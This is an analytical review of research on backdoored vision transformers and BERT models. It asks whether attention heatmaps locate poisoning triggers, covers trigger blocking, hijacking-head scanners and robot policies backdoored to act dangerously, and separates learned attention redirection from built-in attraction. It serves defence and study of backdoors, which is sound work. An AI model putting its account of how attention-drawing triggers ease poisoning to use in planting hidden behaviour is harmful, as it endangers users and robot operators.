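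PatchConv's IoU of 0.27 isn't far above VGG16's 0.19, but blocking stopped 62% of successful attacks on PatchConv and only 11% of those on VGG16. This mismatch probably arises because the maps were always for the predicted class. When the attack fails and the model still predicts "lighter", the map should highlight the lighter, so the square misses the trigger. Subramanya and colleagues don't say whether they left such images out of the average IoU. If they kept them in, a model on which the attack fails more often gets a lower IoU, however good its maps are.

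The last column of the table roughly corrects for this by dividing the average IoU by the ASR. This gives the average IoU on successful attacks, assuming that the reported average includes failed attacks and that they contribute no overlap. The three attention models then score between 0.70 and 0.81, and all the convolutional networks score 0.35 or below. The assumption about how the average was calculated is only a guess, but it would make the IoU figures agree with the blocking results.

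Both measures depend only on the position of the square, so they could have the same values whether the trigger held 90% of the brightness in a map or was only slightly brighter than an object next to it. Subramanya and colleagues didn't measure how much of the heatmap's brightness fell on the trigger.

### Is it the network or the heatmap?

The comparison changes both the network and the heatmap method. To check whether Grad-CAM was the problem, Subramanya and colleagues repeated the blocking test on ResNet18 with two other methods. Score-CAM weights the feature maps by their effect on the class score instead of by gradients, and Full-Gradient combines importance scores for the input with scores for the network's individual feature detectors. The ASR was 41.80% without blocking, 42.60% with Grad-CAM blocking, 42.18% with Score-CAM blocking and 43.20% with Full-Gradient blocking.

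They conclude from this that the cause is the architecture and not the explanation method. That conclusion is too strong, because they tried three methods on one network and never used the same method on both kinds of model. One method that works the same way on any classifier is to slide a black square over every position in the image and record how much the target label's score drops. On an image where the attack succeeded, this should find the trigger in a ResNet as well, because hiding the trigger removes the cause of the wrong label. If so, the trigger can be located from the network's output, and the three heatmap methods miss it.

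PatchConv does most of its processing with convolutions, but its maps still led the square to the trigger. So a transformer encoder doesn't seem to be necessary. An attention step at the end may be enough, if it is read with a map made for attention.

The kind of attack matters too. Subramanya and colleagues note that heatmaps had already worked on convolutional networks under BadNets. In *SoK* (2023), the heatmaps of backdoored ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet models reportedly move to a visible trigger, while those of clean models don't. The ResNet results therefore support only the narrower claim that three common heatmap methods don't rank the trigger highest under HTBA when only the last layer is trained.

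### If the defender doesn't know the size of the trigger

In the main experiments the black square was exactly as large as the trigger, whose size a defender wouldn't normally know. Subramanya and colleagues therefore varied the square from 10 by 10 to 70 by 70 pixels. Accuracy on clean source-class images changed little, and the ASR stayed below its undefended level at every size according to the WACV version ("almost all" according to the preprint). The ASR was lowest at 30 by 30, the trigger's actual size.

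The exact size isn't critical, which is encouraging for a defender, but the minimum ASR at 30 is a bit strange. A 70 by 70 pixel square in roughly the right place would hide the whole trigger more often than a smaller one, so if only hiding the trigger mattered, the ASR should keep falling or level off. The larger square covers almost 10% of the image and may hide enough of the real object to make the correct label less likely. Alternatively, searching for a larger bright region may shift the square away from a small trigger and towards a large object.

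Blacking out the most important 30 by 30 region of the training images lowered ViT-Base's ASR after test-time blocking from 16.4% to 12.6%. Dropping the corresponding tokens instead lowered it to 8.0%, and the ASR without test-time blocking fell from 61.4% to 42.0%.

Blocking also slows inference. It reportedly takes twice the normal time because the model has to classify every image twice, and gradient-weighted rollout needs a backward pass as well.

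### The missing comparison with a clean model

Subramanya and colleagues show no heatmaps from a clean model given the same triggered images. The preprint reports an ASR of 0% for all clean models, so the trigger doesn't produce the target label by itself. But a clean model's heatmap could still be brightest on the trigger, because with a frozen encoder the poisoning can't have changed how any attention weight is computed.

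### A partial replication

Li (2024), in *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay*, independently tested blocking as a baseline for a new defence. The tests used ViT-S, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR10 (everyday objects in ten classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). Li appears to have fine-tuned the whole model, not just the last layer. Li made the maps with the same gradient-weighted rollout method, took the single brightest point without smoothing, and blacked out a 30 by 30 pixel area around it.

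Two of the eleven attacks were BadNets attacks with a small patch in the lower right corner, either plain white or with a grid pattern. The ASR, in percent, changed as follows:

| Data | White patch, before | White patch, after | Grid pattern, before | Grid pattern, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 97.51 | 34.71 | 100.0 | 12.61 |
| GTSRB | 95.70 | 29.05 | 100.0 | 22.03 |
| TinyImageNet | 98.51 | 54.35 | 100.0 | 7.55 |

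Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points in these six cases, about as much as for ViT-Base in the original study. So blocking also works on a different transformer, with different images and a trigger that was visible during training.

How well blocking works evidently depends a good deal on what the trigger looks like. On TinyImageNet, more than half of the attacks with a white patch still succeeded after blocking, compared with fewer than 8% of those with a grid pattern in the same corner. A defender who tested blocking only on the grid pattern would greatly overestimate its effectiveness.

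Blocking also barely affected Trojan-SQ, another attack with a square trigger, whose ASR stayed above 99% on all three collections. Li reports only success rates and accuracies for blocking, so it's unclear whether the black square missed this trigger or covered too little of it. Li didn't try blocking on convolutional networks, so the replication supports Subramanya and colleagues' finding for transformers but doesn't test the contrast with convolutional networks.

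## How often does attention converge on the trigger, and in which layers?

The blocking experiments covered only a few kinds of model, and their maps combine all layers and heads. To learn how common the effect is and where in the network it happens, researchers have to train many models and check each head for it. In *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*, Lyu and colleagues trained 600 vision transformers on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and 600 on CIFAR-10. They put a backdoor in half of each group.

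They followed the *BadNets* recipe and poisoned 10% to 20% of the training images. Each trigger was 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 pixels, had one of six shapes, such as a star or a Greek lambda, and always appeared in the same colour and place. They trained the MNIST models from scratch and started the CIFAR-10 models from public weights trained on a larger version of ImageNet. The average ASR was 97.50% on MNIST and 95.75% on CIFAR-10, and the backdoors lowered average clean accuracy by less than 0.6 points.

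### What counts as a hijacking head

Lyu and colleagues call a head a hijacking head if enough tokens give their largest attention weight to the trigger token. With *n* tokens and the trigger at token *k*, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j A_{ij} = k\right] > \alpha$$

The bracket equals 1 if token *i* gives more weight to *k* than to any other token, and 0 otherwise. α is 0.3 for both image datasets. The head must also meet the condition on more than five images from a fixed set.

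The CIFAR-10 checkpoint splits a 224 by 224 pixel image into 32 by 32 pixel patches, which gives 49 patches, or 50 tokens with the class token. So at least 16 of the 50 tokens must rank the trigger first for a head to count. The class token is treated the same as any other token, so a head can count even if its class token doesn't attend to the trigger, as long as 16 patches rank the trigger first. A head doesn't count if only its class token attends to the trigger, even if that token gives the trigger all its attention.

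The definition also doesn't account for the size of the weights. A token counts as pointing to the trigger if it gives the trigger 3% of its attention and each of the other 49 tokens just under 2%, but not if it gives the trigger 45% and itself 50%. The count therefore measures how many tokens attend to the trigger more than to any other token, which is related to attention concentration but isn't the same thing.

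Large triggers may also cause an undercount. If Lyu and colleagues enlarged the 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images to the 224 pixels the checkpoint expects, a 5 by 5 trigger became 35 pixels wide, too wide for one patch. Different tokens could then attend most to different neighbouring trigger patches, and a head might miss the threshold even though nearly every token was attending to the trigger.

### How common the heads are

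| Models | With at least one hijacking head | Hijacking heads per model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, backdoored | 99.33% | 7.95 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 17.67% | 0.24 |
| MNIST, backdoored | 96.33% | 21.83 |
| MNIST, clean | 64.33% | 2.10 |

Each row covers 300 models, so the heads appeared in 298 backdoored models and 53 clean ones on CIFAR-10, and in 289 backdoored models and 193 clean ones on MNIST. Under this recipe, almost every backdoored model has some heads that converge on the trigger. A working backdoor in any of the 13 exceptions would show that the attack doesn't need these heads. But Lyu and colleagues report ASR only as an average, so the backdoor may have worked poorly in those 13 models.

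The share of all heads is harder to determine. Lyu and colleagues report 12 layers of eight heads each, or 96 heads, in both the main text and the appendix. But the checkpoint they name for CIFAR-10 is a ViT-Base, which normally has 12 heads per layer, or 144 in total. The 7.95 hijacking heads are about 8% of the first total and 5.5% of the second. The saved weights could be loaded into a model with eight wider heads, since the token length of 768 is divisible by eight, but this would divide the weights differently from the heads learned in the original training. Alternatively, the description may be wrong for these models. The MNIST models had no checkpoint and could actually have eight heads per layer, in which case about 23% of their heads were hijacking heads.

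In a typical backdoored CIFAR-10 model, fewer than one in ten heads meet the definition even when the trigger is in the image, so averaging over heads could hide the effect.

The figures come from one recipe, six shapes and two datasets of very small images, so we can't tell from them how common the heads are under a blended trigger or in models trained on large photographs. Lyu's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, lists the study only as a preprint, so it may not have been peer reviewed.

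### Why do so many clean MNIST models have them?

If nearly two thirds of clean models have a hijacking head, finding one is weak evidence of a backdoor. The proportion may be this high partly because a head needs to converge on the pattern in only six images to count. This threshold doesn't separate heads that converge on it occasionally from heads that do so every time.

The images probably matter too. An MNIST image is mostly black, and its blank patches differ only in position. A trigger pasted on an empty area is one of the few patches with any content, so a head that responds to pen strokes might make many tokens attend to it even without a backdoor. In a CIFAR-10 photograph, most other patches have content too. This is only a guess, and the MNIST models also differ in not being pretrained, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

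The number of hijacking heads distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones much better than whether a model has any. Among MNIST models with at least one hijacking head, clean models have 3.3 on average and backdoored models have 22.7.

### How the model scanner copes

Lyu and colleagues used the heads to build a scanner that classifies models as backdoored or clean without access to the trigger. It classified 97% of the MNIST models and 99% of the CIFAR-10 models correctly. Labeling every MNIST model with a hijacking head as backdoored, and the rest as clean, would have correctly classified 289 backdoored models and 107 clean ones, or 66% of the 600.

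The scanner does better because it looks at labels before it looks at attention:

1. Paste random patterns of 3 by 3 pixels on clean images that all have the same true label.
2. Keep a pattern only if it sends more than 80% of the images to one particular wrong label and lowers the model's average confidence in the true label below 10%.
3. Paste each remaining pattern on clean images and look for hijacking heads. If there are any, call the model backdoored.

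A clean MNIST model may well have heads that converge on a small bright pattern, but such a pattern rarely forces a wrong label, so the scanner usually discards it at step 2. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, an accuracy of 97% means the scanner wrongly flagged at most about 6% of the clean ones.

Lyu and colleagues report no result for the label filter alone, so it is unclear how much of this accuracy is due to attention. Another of their tests suggests that attention contributes little on MNIST. In their method, a head counts only if the share of tokens pointing to the trigger exceeds α. They raised α from 0.3 to 0.9, and the accuracy stayed at 0.97 throughout. They present this as a sign that the method is robust. But if attention decided many cases, such a large change should have altered some verdicts, unless nearly all the tokens in these heads point to the trigger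 anyway.

The test used a second version of the scanner, which replaces the simple rule in step 3 with a linear classifier trained on known models. The classifier's inputs are the number of hijacking heads, the average attention on the pattern, and how often and how confidently the model gives the wrong label. It could be relying mostly on the labels, so the 97% is good evidence for the whole procedure but rather weak evidence that attention alone can identify a backdoored model.

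The four older scanners in the comparison classified 43% to 60% of the vision transformers correctly, which is close to guessing. Those scanners were designed for convolutional networks, as Lyu and colleagues point out, so beating them is also little evidence about attention.

### Where the heads are

On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, most of the hijacking heads are in the deeper layers. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the trigger token can carry high-level features in these layers. However, by that depth the token also holds information from other patches.

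The last layer needs separate treatment, because the label depends only on the class token's final state. If a last-layer head owes its place in the count to *patch* tokens alone, the attention that got it counted can't have helped to produce the wrong label. (Lyu and colleagues also switched off the hijacking heads, which is a more direct test of what they do.)

They also measured *average attention distance*, the average distance from a token to the other tokens, weighted by how much attention it gives each one. When a backdoored model receives an image with its trigger, this distance rises sharply, especially in the deeper layers. It doesn't rise when they paste a random pattern on the image instead, and in clean models it stays about the same whatever they paste.

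Lyu and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model gather more global information, but geometry could also explain the rise in attention distance. On a 7 by 7 grid, tokens that spread their attention evenly over all the patches have an average distance of about 3.6 patch widths. The average is 4.7 if they all attend only to a corner patch, and 2.7 if they all attend only to the central patch. So attention that converges on a trigger near the edge will tend to have a longer average distance, even though every token is taking its information from a single patch. The comparison with the random pattern is more informative, because it shows that backdoored models don't respond this way to just any small addition.

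The same pattern was first measured in language models. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) used almost the same definition of a head whose attention moves to a trigger word, and found these heads mostly in the last three of 12 layers. A follow-up, *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), found an average attention weight on trigger tokens of 0.125 in backdoored models and 0.042 in clean ones.

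### Newer evidence from robots

Recent work on robot policies also shows the effect in the deeper layers, with an important exception. These policies are vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) backdoored two of them so that an object in view, such as a checkerboard or a red bottle cap, made the robot do something dangerous, like hitting a table.

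Li and colleagues then compared attention heatmaps from different layers of a vision transformer. In the shallow layers, the maps for clean and triggered images looked much alike. In the deeper layers, attention shifted from the robot's target object to the trigger. This agrees with the count in the digit and CIFAR-10 models and extends the finding to physical objects in a real scene. But they show example heatmaps and give no numbers for each layer, so we can't tell at what depth the shift begins or how often it happens.

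Their defence gives some indirect support. It searches for the trigger among patches that have unusual features and receive a lot of attention from the middle layer onwards, then reconstructs that part of the image. They scored the defence by averaging the success rate on clean tasks with the percentage of attacks that failed. Over four tasks, the score was 87.5 with the attention step and 78.8 when they replaced it with a random choice of patches. So attention in the second half of the network helps to find the trigger, but they report no comparison with attention from the first half, which would be needed to show that depth matters.

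*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), whose team overlaps with that of the first study, reports the exception. It examined two attacks on robot policies, BadVLA and INFUSE, and found that patches near the trigger received unusual amounts of attention under both. Under BadVLA this happened mostly in the middle and deep layers, as expected, but under INFUSE it peaked earlier. INFUSE puts the backdoor in parts of the model that later fine-tuning hardly changes, which may help explain the difference.

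Fu and colleagues also found that the trigger does not always receive the most attention overall. They therefore look for patches whose attention rises with depth. They score each patch by dividing the attention it receives in the late layers by its average over all layers. A patch that gets 1% on average and 3% in the late layers scores 3, while one that gets 4% in every layer scores only 1. Their late layers are where the policy combines the image with the instruction and chooses an action, so attention to the trigger may rise at a different depth in an image classifier's encoder.

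*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) follows triggers through the layers using the model's internal activations instead of attention weights. It looks for a direction in those activations that controls the backdoor, and traces it from layer to layer. It reports that the layers in which models learn a given trigger pattern often behave similarly across datasets and poisoning rates. If the same is true of attention, the study of 1,200 models may have found convergence in deep layers because its triggers were small pasted shapes, and another kind of trigger could show up at a different depth.

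An attack like INFUSE might leave its clearest trace in a much earlier layer, so anyone who looks only at the last layer's attention could miss it. Huang and colleagues avoid choosing a layer by measuring agreement and disagreement between heads in every layer and keeping the highest scores.

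## Does backdoor training create the concentration, or does the trigger attract attention by itself?

Attention may concentrate on a trigger patch because training on poisoned images taught the encoder to attend to it (*learned redirection*). The trigger may also be the kind of patch that any pretrained transformer attends to, perhaps because it is bright and has sharp edges (*built-in attraction*). In that case, attention would concentrate there even without poisoning. Both explanations can hold for the same model.

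A defender needs to know how much of the concentration comes from backdoor training and how much from the trigger itself. If training causes it, strong attention on a small square is a sign that somebody has tampered with the model. But if a trigger attracts attention by itself, a clean model could produce the same heatmap for a photograph with a price sticker in it.

### Comparing two models and two patches

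To separate the two explanations, we can compare a backdoored model with a clean one. Fine-tuning changes attention even without a backdoor, so the clean model should start from the same weights and train equally long on the same images without the poison. We then run each model on the same photographs twice, once with the trigger and once with a control patch in the same position, and record how much attention the patch receives.

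The control should match the trigger in size and contrast without activating the backdoor. If the trigger is a square of random colours, the same square turned upside down might work, provided the backdoored model still labels the image correctly. A plain white trigger is harder to match, because any equally bright square looks much like it.

The numbers below are invented. They give the percentage of the class token's attention that falls on the patch.

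| Explanation | Clean model, control | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, control | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned redirection | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Built-in attraction to any such patch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Built-in attraction to this pattern | 2 | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| A mixture | 10 | 15 | 12 | 40 |

Anyone who tested only the backdoored model with the trigger would get 40% every time and could not tell these cases apart.

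In the mixture, a patch of this size and contrast draws 10% in the clean model whatever its pattern. The trigger's pattern adds 5 points, and poisoned training adds 2 points for the control. If these effects simply added up, the trigger would get 17% in the backdoored model. It gets 40%, so the other 23 points are attention that training has attached to this particular trigger. With *B* for the backdoored model, *C* for the clean one, and subscripts for the trigger and the control, the calculation is

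$$(B_{\text{trigger}} - B_{\text{control}}) - (C_{\text{trigger}} - C_{\text{control}}) = (40 - 12) - (15 - 10) = 23$$

The same calculation gives 38 for pure learned redirection and 0 for both kinds of built-in attraction. It works less well when the trigger already gets most of the attention in the clean model, because a share of 90% can rise by at most 10 points. In that case it would be better to compare the attention scores before the softmax.

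### What a frozen encoder rules out

For the best-known heatmaps, we can work out part of the answer without measuring anything. Subramanya and colleagues trained only the classification head of their models on the poisoned data. The attention weights of head *h* in layer *l* depend on the image *x* and on the encoder's parameters θ. The classification head, with weights *W* and offsets *b*, comes in only afterwards, when it turns the class token's final state *z* into class scores *y*:

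$$A^{(l,h)} = A^{(l,h)}(x;\theta), \qquad y = W\,z(x;\theta) + b$$

Poisoning changed *W* and *b* but not θ, so the backdoored model has the same attention weights as the clean one on every image, including images with the trigger. The result of the four-way comparison must therefore be exactly 0. Plain rollout must also be the same in both models, because it uses only attention weights.

Gradient-weighted rollout can change, because it also uses the gradient of a class score. By the chain rule,

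$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{ij}} = w_c \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

where *w* with subscript *c* is the row of *W* for class *c*. The other factor depends only on the frozen encoder, so for a given class, poisoning can alter the map only through that row.

In an invented example, the final state *z* has two numbers, and the class token gives the trigger patch a weight of 0.1 and a patch on a bike's wheel a weight of 0.2. More attention to the trigger would move *z* in the direction (3, 0), and more attention to the wheel would move it in the direction (0, 2). If the clean head's weights for "iPod" are (0.2, 0.5), the gradients are 0.6 for the trigger and 1.0 for the wheel. Multiplying by the attention weights gives 0.06 and 0.20, so the wheel is brighter in the map. If poisoning changes the head's weights to (1.0, 0.5) but leaves the attention the same, the gradients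 become 3.0 and 1.0 and the products become 0.30 and 0.20, so the trigger is brighter.

The maps also depend on the class they are computed for, which here is the predicted class. On a triggered picture of a mountain bike, a clean model would normally predict "mountain bike" and a backdoored one "iPod", so the two maps would differ even if the head had barely changed. A fair comparison would compute the "iPod" map for both models.

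So these heatmaps don't show that poisoning redirects attention, even if they locate the trigger accurately. Subramanya and colleagues call the highlighting of triggers an inherent property of transformer architectures, which fits better with the idea that the trigger attracts attention by itself. But the pretrained encoder doesn't have to give the trigger a large share of attention, since in the example a patch with half the wheel's attention became the brightest.

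The attack's success shows that the pretrained encoder already passes some of the trigger's content to the class token through attention, because a new head could not react to the trigger otherwise. One could measure how much attention the trigger gets by pasting it on some photographs and running plain rollout on the public pretrained model, which requires no training.

### White squares on and off the patch grid

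Yuan and colleagues' maps of DeiT-T highlight a plain white square when it fills one patch, but not when it is misaligned with the patch grid. A blended trigger changes the maps little.

How the maps bear on the two explanations depends on whether Yuan and colleagues made them with a clean or a poisoned model, and the caption identifies the model only as "DeiT-T". There are hints that it was clean. The same caption covers the white squares, the blend and two triggers of their own design, whereas in their attack tests they trained separate backdoored models for different triggers. They also use the maps to explain why transformers are sensitive to patch-aligned triggers, which makes the most sense if the attention was there before the poisoning. But they discuss the maps together with attack success rates, which they measured on poisoned models, so the model could have been either.

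If the model was clean, a plain white square attracts attention without backdoor training, as long as it lines up with the patch grid. This is plausibly because a square that fills a patch produces an all-white token, while a shifted square leaves parts of the photograph in every token it touches. If the model was poisoned, the attention map combines the effects of backdoor training with those of the square itself, and we can't separate them.

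Before poisoning any data for their own attack, BadViT, Yuan and colleagues chose a trigger that already draws a pretrained model's attention. Finding the same concentration in the backdoored model is therefore not evidence that backdoor training taught the model to redirect its attention. They report that the trigger also draws attention on images from three other datasets, including CIFAR-10, so the effect doesn't depend on ImageNet images.

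The attack needs backdoor training as well as attention on the trigger. Six clean models gave the attacker's target label to at most 0.02% of images with this trigger, below the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

But the attention may make the training easier. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, the ASR on DeiT-T was 95.25% for the BadViT trigger and 0.02% for a white square in the same patch. The white square needed ten times as much poisoned data (2%) to reach 94.19%. Perhaps training has less to change when other tokens already attend strongly to the trigger patch. The gap could also come from the triggers' appearance, since a white square may be harder to tell apart from an overexposed sky or a blank wall.

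The same ambiguity affects other attacks. *PASTA* (2026), which proposes a stealthier trigger, describes a series of attacks on vision transformers that optimize patch-sized triggers for maximum attention. A heatmap from one of these attacks would probably be bright on the trigger under either explanation, so it can't distinguish between them.

### Patches that draw attention in clean transformers

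Research on *adversarial patches* gives cleaner evidence about whether a patch can attract attention without backdoor training. An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker alters to make an existing model fail. The attacker doesn't change the model or its training data, so any attention the patch draws comes from ordinary training.

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Jindong Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) altered single patches of ImageNet photographs, either with an ordinary corruption at its highest level or with a pattern computed to make the model misclassify the photograph. They tested two sizes of DeiT, along with ResNets of similar size that they had trained with the same settings.

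In their rollout maps, attention moved towards the adversarial patches, but corrupted patches that covered the main object received less attention than before. So an odd-looking patch does not automatically attract a transformer's attention. This counts against the simplest version of built-in attraction, in which a trigger stands out because it doesn't belong in the photograph. It doesn't rule out attraction to a crisp white or coloured square, because corruption degrades what is already in the patch rather than adding a new object.

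Besides showing maps for example images, Gu and colleagues measured how often the pixel with the largest gradient of the predicted class's score fell inside the adversarial patch. It did in 9.63% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.25% for ResNet50. The patch's share of the total gradient was 2.21% for DeiT-small, about four times what it would be if the gradient were spread evenly over the image, and 0.55% for ResNet50, almost exactly an even share.

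These figures support a contrast between transformers and convolutional networks, but they are modest. In DeiT-small, the largest gradient lay outside the patch in about nine cases out of ten. Gradients also measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which is not the same as attention.

Alignment with the grid mattered here as well. When Gu and colleagues moved a finished adversarial patch by one pixel, it fooled DeiT-small less than 0.3% of the time. When they moved it 16 pixels along one axis, so that it filled a neighbouring image patch, it worked about 8% of the time. On ResNet50, the rate was 0.31% or less for both moves. They think the aligned patch still works because it can still attract attention. This resembles Yuan and colleagues' result with white squares, but a computed pattern is much more fragile than a plain square, so a one-pixel shift may ruin it for reasons unrelated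 to attention.

Their patches also hardly worked on other photographs or other models. A backdoor trigger has to work on nearly any photograph, so a pattern that draws attention in the one image it was computed for is weak evidence that a fixed trigger would draw attention across photographs.

### Why one patch can draw attention from everywhere

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain how a patch can attract attention in a clean transformer. Every token's query is compared with the same set of keys, and in the heads they examined, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. If a patch's content moves its key towards the queries, the patch becomes a better match for nearly all of them.

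This effect can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose all the queries in a head have a component of length 10 in a shared direction, and each key has 64 entries, so the model divides each dot product by √64 = 8. Moving one key by 4 units in the shared direction raises its score with every query by 10 × 4 / 8 = 5. If all 196 patches started with equal scores, its patch would go from about 0.5% of each token's attention to about 43%. If the queries pointed in all directions instead, the same move would raise some scores and lower others.

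Ordinary training seems to create the conditions for this concentration. Lovisotto and colleagues examined the product of the query and key matrices, which determines how strongly a change in a token can affect its attention scores. The product's largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector, was about 0.8 in the first layer of a ViT-Base with random weights, 61 in the first layer of a trained ViT-Base, and 175 in that of a trained DeiT-B. The trained models' values were smaller in later layers but still well above those of a random network.

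Under both explanations, the trigger attracts attention because its pixels produce a key near the queries. The pixels may do this without backdoor training (built-in attraction), or only after training on poisoned images changes the encoder (learned redirection).

Lovisotto and colleagues showed that patches made to attract attention draw most of it in some heads, but they also argue that ordinary adversarial patches have little or no effect on attention weights. A change in a patch can affect a head's output through the attention weights or through the values. When they compared the two on one photograph, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values, so an attack that follows the gradient mostly changes the values.

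This seems to conflict with the findings of Gu and colleagues, whose patches were optimized only to cause a wrong label but still attracted attention in the rollout maps. I think both can be right. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the direction in which an attack would be pushed, not how much attention had moved by the end, and Gu and colleagues ran their attack for as many as 10,000 steps. Changing the values in one layer also changes the tokens that enter the next layer, and therefore their keys. Finally, a median over tokens and heads doesn't show how a few unusual heads behave.

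Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, found a similar effect in a clean DeiT-S. Even an adversarial attack that changed every pixel very slightly barely affected the attention maps in any layer, while replacing the content of a single patch changed them a lot. That matches the difference between patches and blends in Yuan and colleagues' maps. However, Fu and colleagues put no limit on how much the patch could change and designed the change partly to draw attention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confining the change to one place.

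All of these patches were found by searching for a pattern that affects the model. None of these studies measured how much attention an ordinary trigger, such as a coloured square pasted on photographs, draws in a clean transformer.

### Encoders trained on poisoned data

The best evidence that backdoor training redirects attention to the trigger comes from the 1,200 small-image models in *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*. Training on poisoned images could change the backdoored models' attention layers, and nobody had optimized the trigger shapes to draw attention.

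Clean models had 3% as many hijacking heads as backdoored models on CIFAR-10, and about 10% as many on MNIST. If the clean models were shown the same triggers, these figures are a rough estimate of how much of the effect occurs without backdoor training. The rest would be due to training on poisoned images.

Lyu and colleagues also came close to running the four-way comparison when they measured average attention distance. Of the four cases, the distance rose sharply only when backdoored models were given the real trigger, as expected if backdoor training teaches the model to redirect its attention.

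The trigger's position affects this measure, but position alone can't explain why the distance rose in backdoored models and not in clean ones. The backdoored models must have distributed their attention differently. The control is less convincing, because Lyu and colleagues don't say that they matched the random pattern to the trigger's contrast or position.

They also compared each model's internal representations of the same images with and without the trigger. Across many layers, the two sets of representations were much less similar in backdoored MNIST models than in clean ones. This fits the idea that backdoor training teaches the model to redirect attention to the trigger, but any working backdoor in the encoder would have to change the representations, whether or not the trigger received extra attention.

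Lyu's dissertation reports a parallel result for BERT, a language model, trained to classify text as positive or negative. Clean models gave similar attention to trigger words and other words in the same text. Backdoored models gave far more attention to the trigger words, but their attention stayed normal when the text contained no trigger. The other words are an imperfect control because, unlike the trigger, they belong in the sentence. Still, if an out-of-place word attracted attention by itself, it should have done so in the clean models too.

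*BackdoorIDS* (2026), which presents a method for detecting triggered images in backdoored vision encoders, makes the broadest claim. It reports that an active trigger, whether a patch or a blend, leaves almost no attention for the image's ordinary content. Yuan and colleagues saw no such change with a blended trigger. Differences in training may explain this. They fine-tuned for only one pass through the data at a low learning rate, which may have barely changed the attention layers, whereas *BackdoorIDS* deals with attacks on the encoder itself.

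*BackdoorIDS* bases the claim on a comparison of clean and triggered images in backdoored encoders, and it doesn't test the same images in a clean encoder. A faint blended trigger seems unlikely to attract that much attention by itself, so the more natural explanation is that the encoder learned to redirect attention during backdoor training. But a blended trigger shares every patch with the photograph underneath, and each attention weight applies to a whole patch, so the weights alone can't separate attention to the trigger from attention to the photograph.

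## Does the attention on the trigger cause the wrong prediction?

Even if backdoor training has taught a model to attend to the trigger, that attention may be a side effect of the backdoor rather than the cause of the wrong prediction. Several groups have tested this by intervening in models, but their experiments on vision transformers either changed more than the attention weights or let those weights adjust on their own.

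### A large weight can have a small effect

When a head gathers information for the class token, each patch contributes its attention weight times a transformed value vector. If *x* with index *j* is the state of token *j*, *a* with the same index is its weight, and the matrices turn the state into a value and then into the head's output, the head adds

$$o = \sum_j a_j f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = x_j W_V W_O$$

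*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring a token's contribution by the length of the product *a* · *f*(*x*) instead of by the weight.

Suppose a picture of a mountain bike carries a trigger for "iPod". In this invented example, the first number in each vector is evidence for "iPod" and the second for "mountain bike".

| Patch | Weight | Transformed value | Contribution |
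|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.6 | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0) |
| Wheel | 0.1 | (0, 6) | (0, 0.6) |
| All others | 0.3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The trigger gets six times as much attention as the wheel but contributes half as much, and the head still favours "mountain bike". Value vectors can differ a lot in length in real models too. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that tokens that get little attention can have very long value vectors.

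But a small value doesn't make a large weight harmless, because the weights have to add up to 1. If the trigger's 0.6 went to the other patches in proportion to their weights, the wheel would get 0.25 and the output would be (0, 1.5). So the main effect of the attention on the trigger was to cut the evidence for "mountain bike" from 1.5 to 0.6. In general, taking a weight *a* away from trigger patch *t* and sharing it out like this changes the output by

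$$\Delta o = \frac{a}{1-a}\,\bigl(o - f(x_t)\bigr)$$

which is zero if the trigger's vector equals the head's output, however large *a* is. A backdoor could therefore use attention to bring in evidence for the target label, to crowd out evidence for the true one, or both. Crowding out alone wouldn't explain why the model chooses the attacker's label over all the other wrong ones.

### Is attention an explanation?

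Language researchers had a well-known argument about this in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text models with a single attention layer on top of an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word and carries information forward. They compared the attention on each word with the gradient of the prediction with respect to that word. Average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their tasks, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the same ranking.

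Jain and Wallace also changed only the attention weights, leaving everything else the same. In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to the word "waste". They found a very different set of weights that gave almost the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that one can't say the model made its prediction *because* it attended to "waste".

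Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each text, which gives far more freedom than a trained model has. They instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, and succeeded, though the attention could not move as far without affecting the predictions. They then gave the attention weights to a simpler model that looks at each word by itself. On film-review sentences, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.824 with the original weights, 0.812 with equal weights and 0.592 with the alternative ones. So the original attention held useful information about the words, even though the first model could make the same predictions with different attention.

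Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed attention by training them with equal attention weights on every word. On one news task, the F1 score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. They argue that researchers can't use such a task to test whether attention explains a model's predictions.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that a model can make the same prediction with different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that earlier work had largely not answered whether high attention weights *lead* a model to its prediction.

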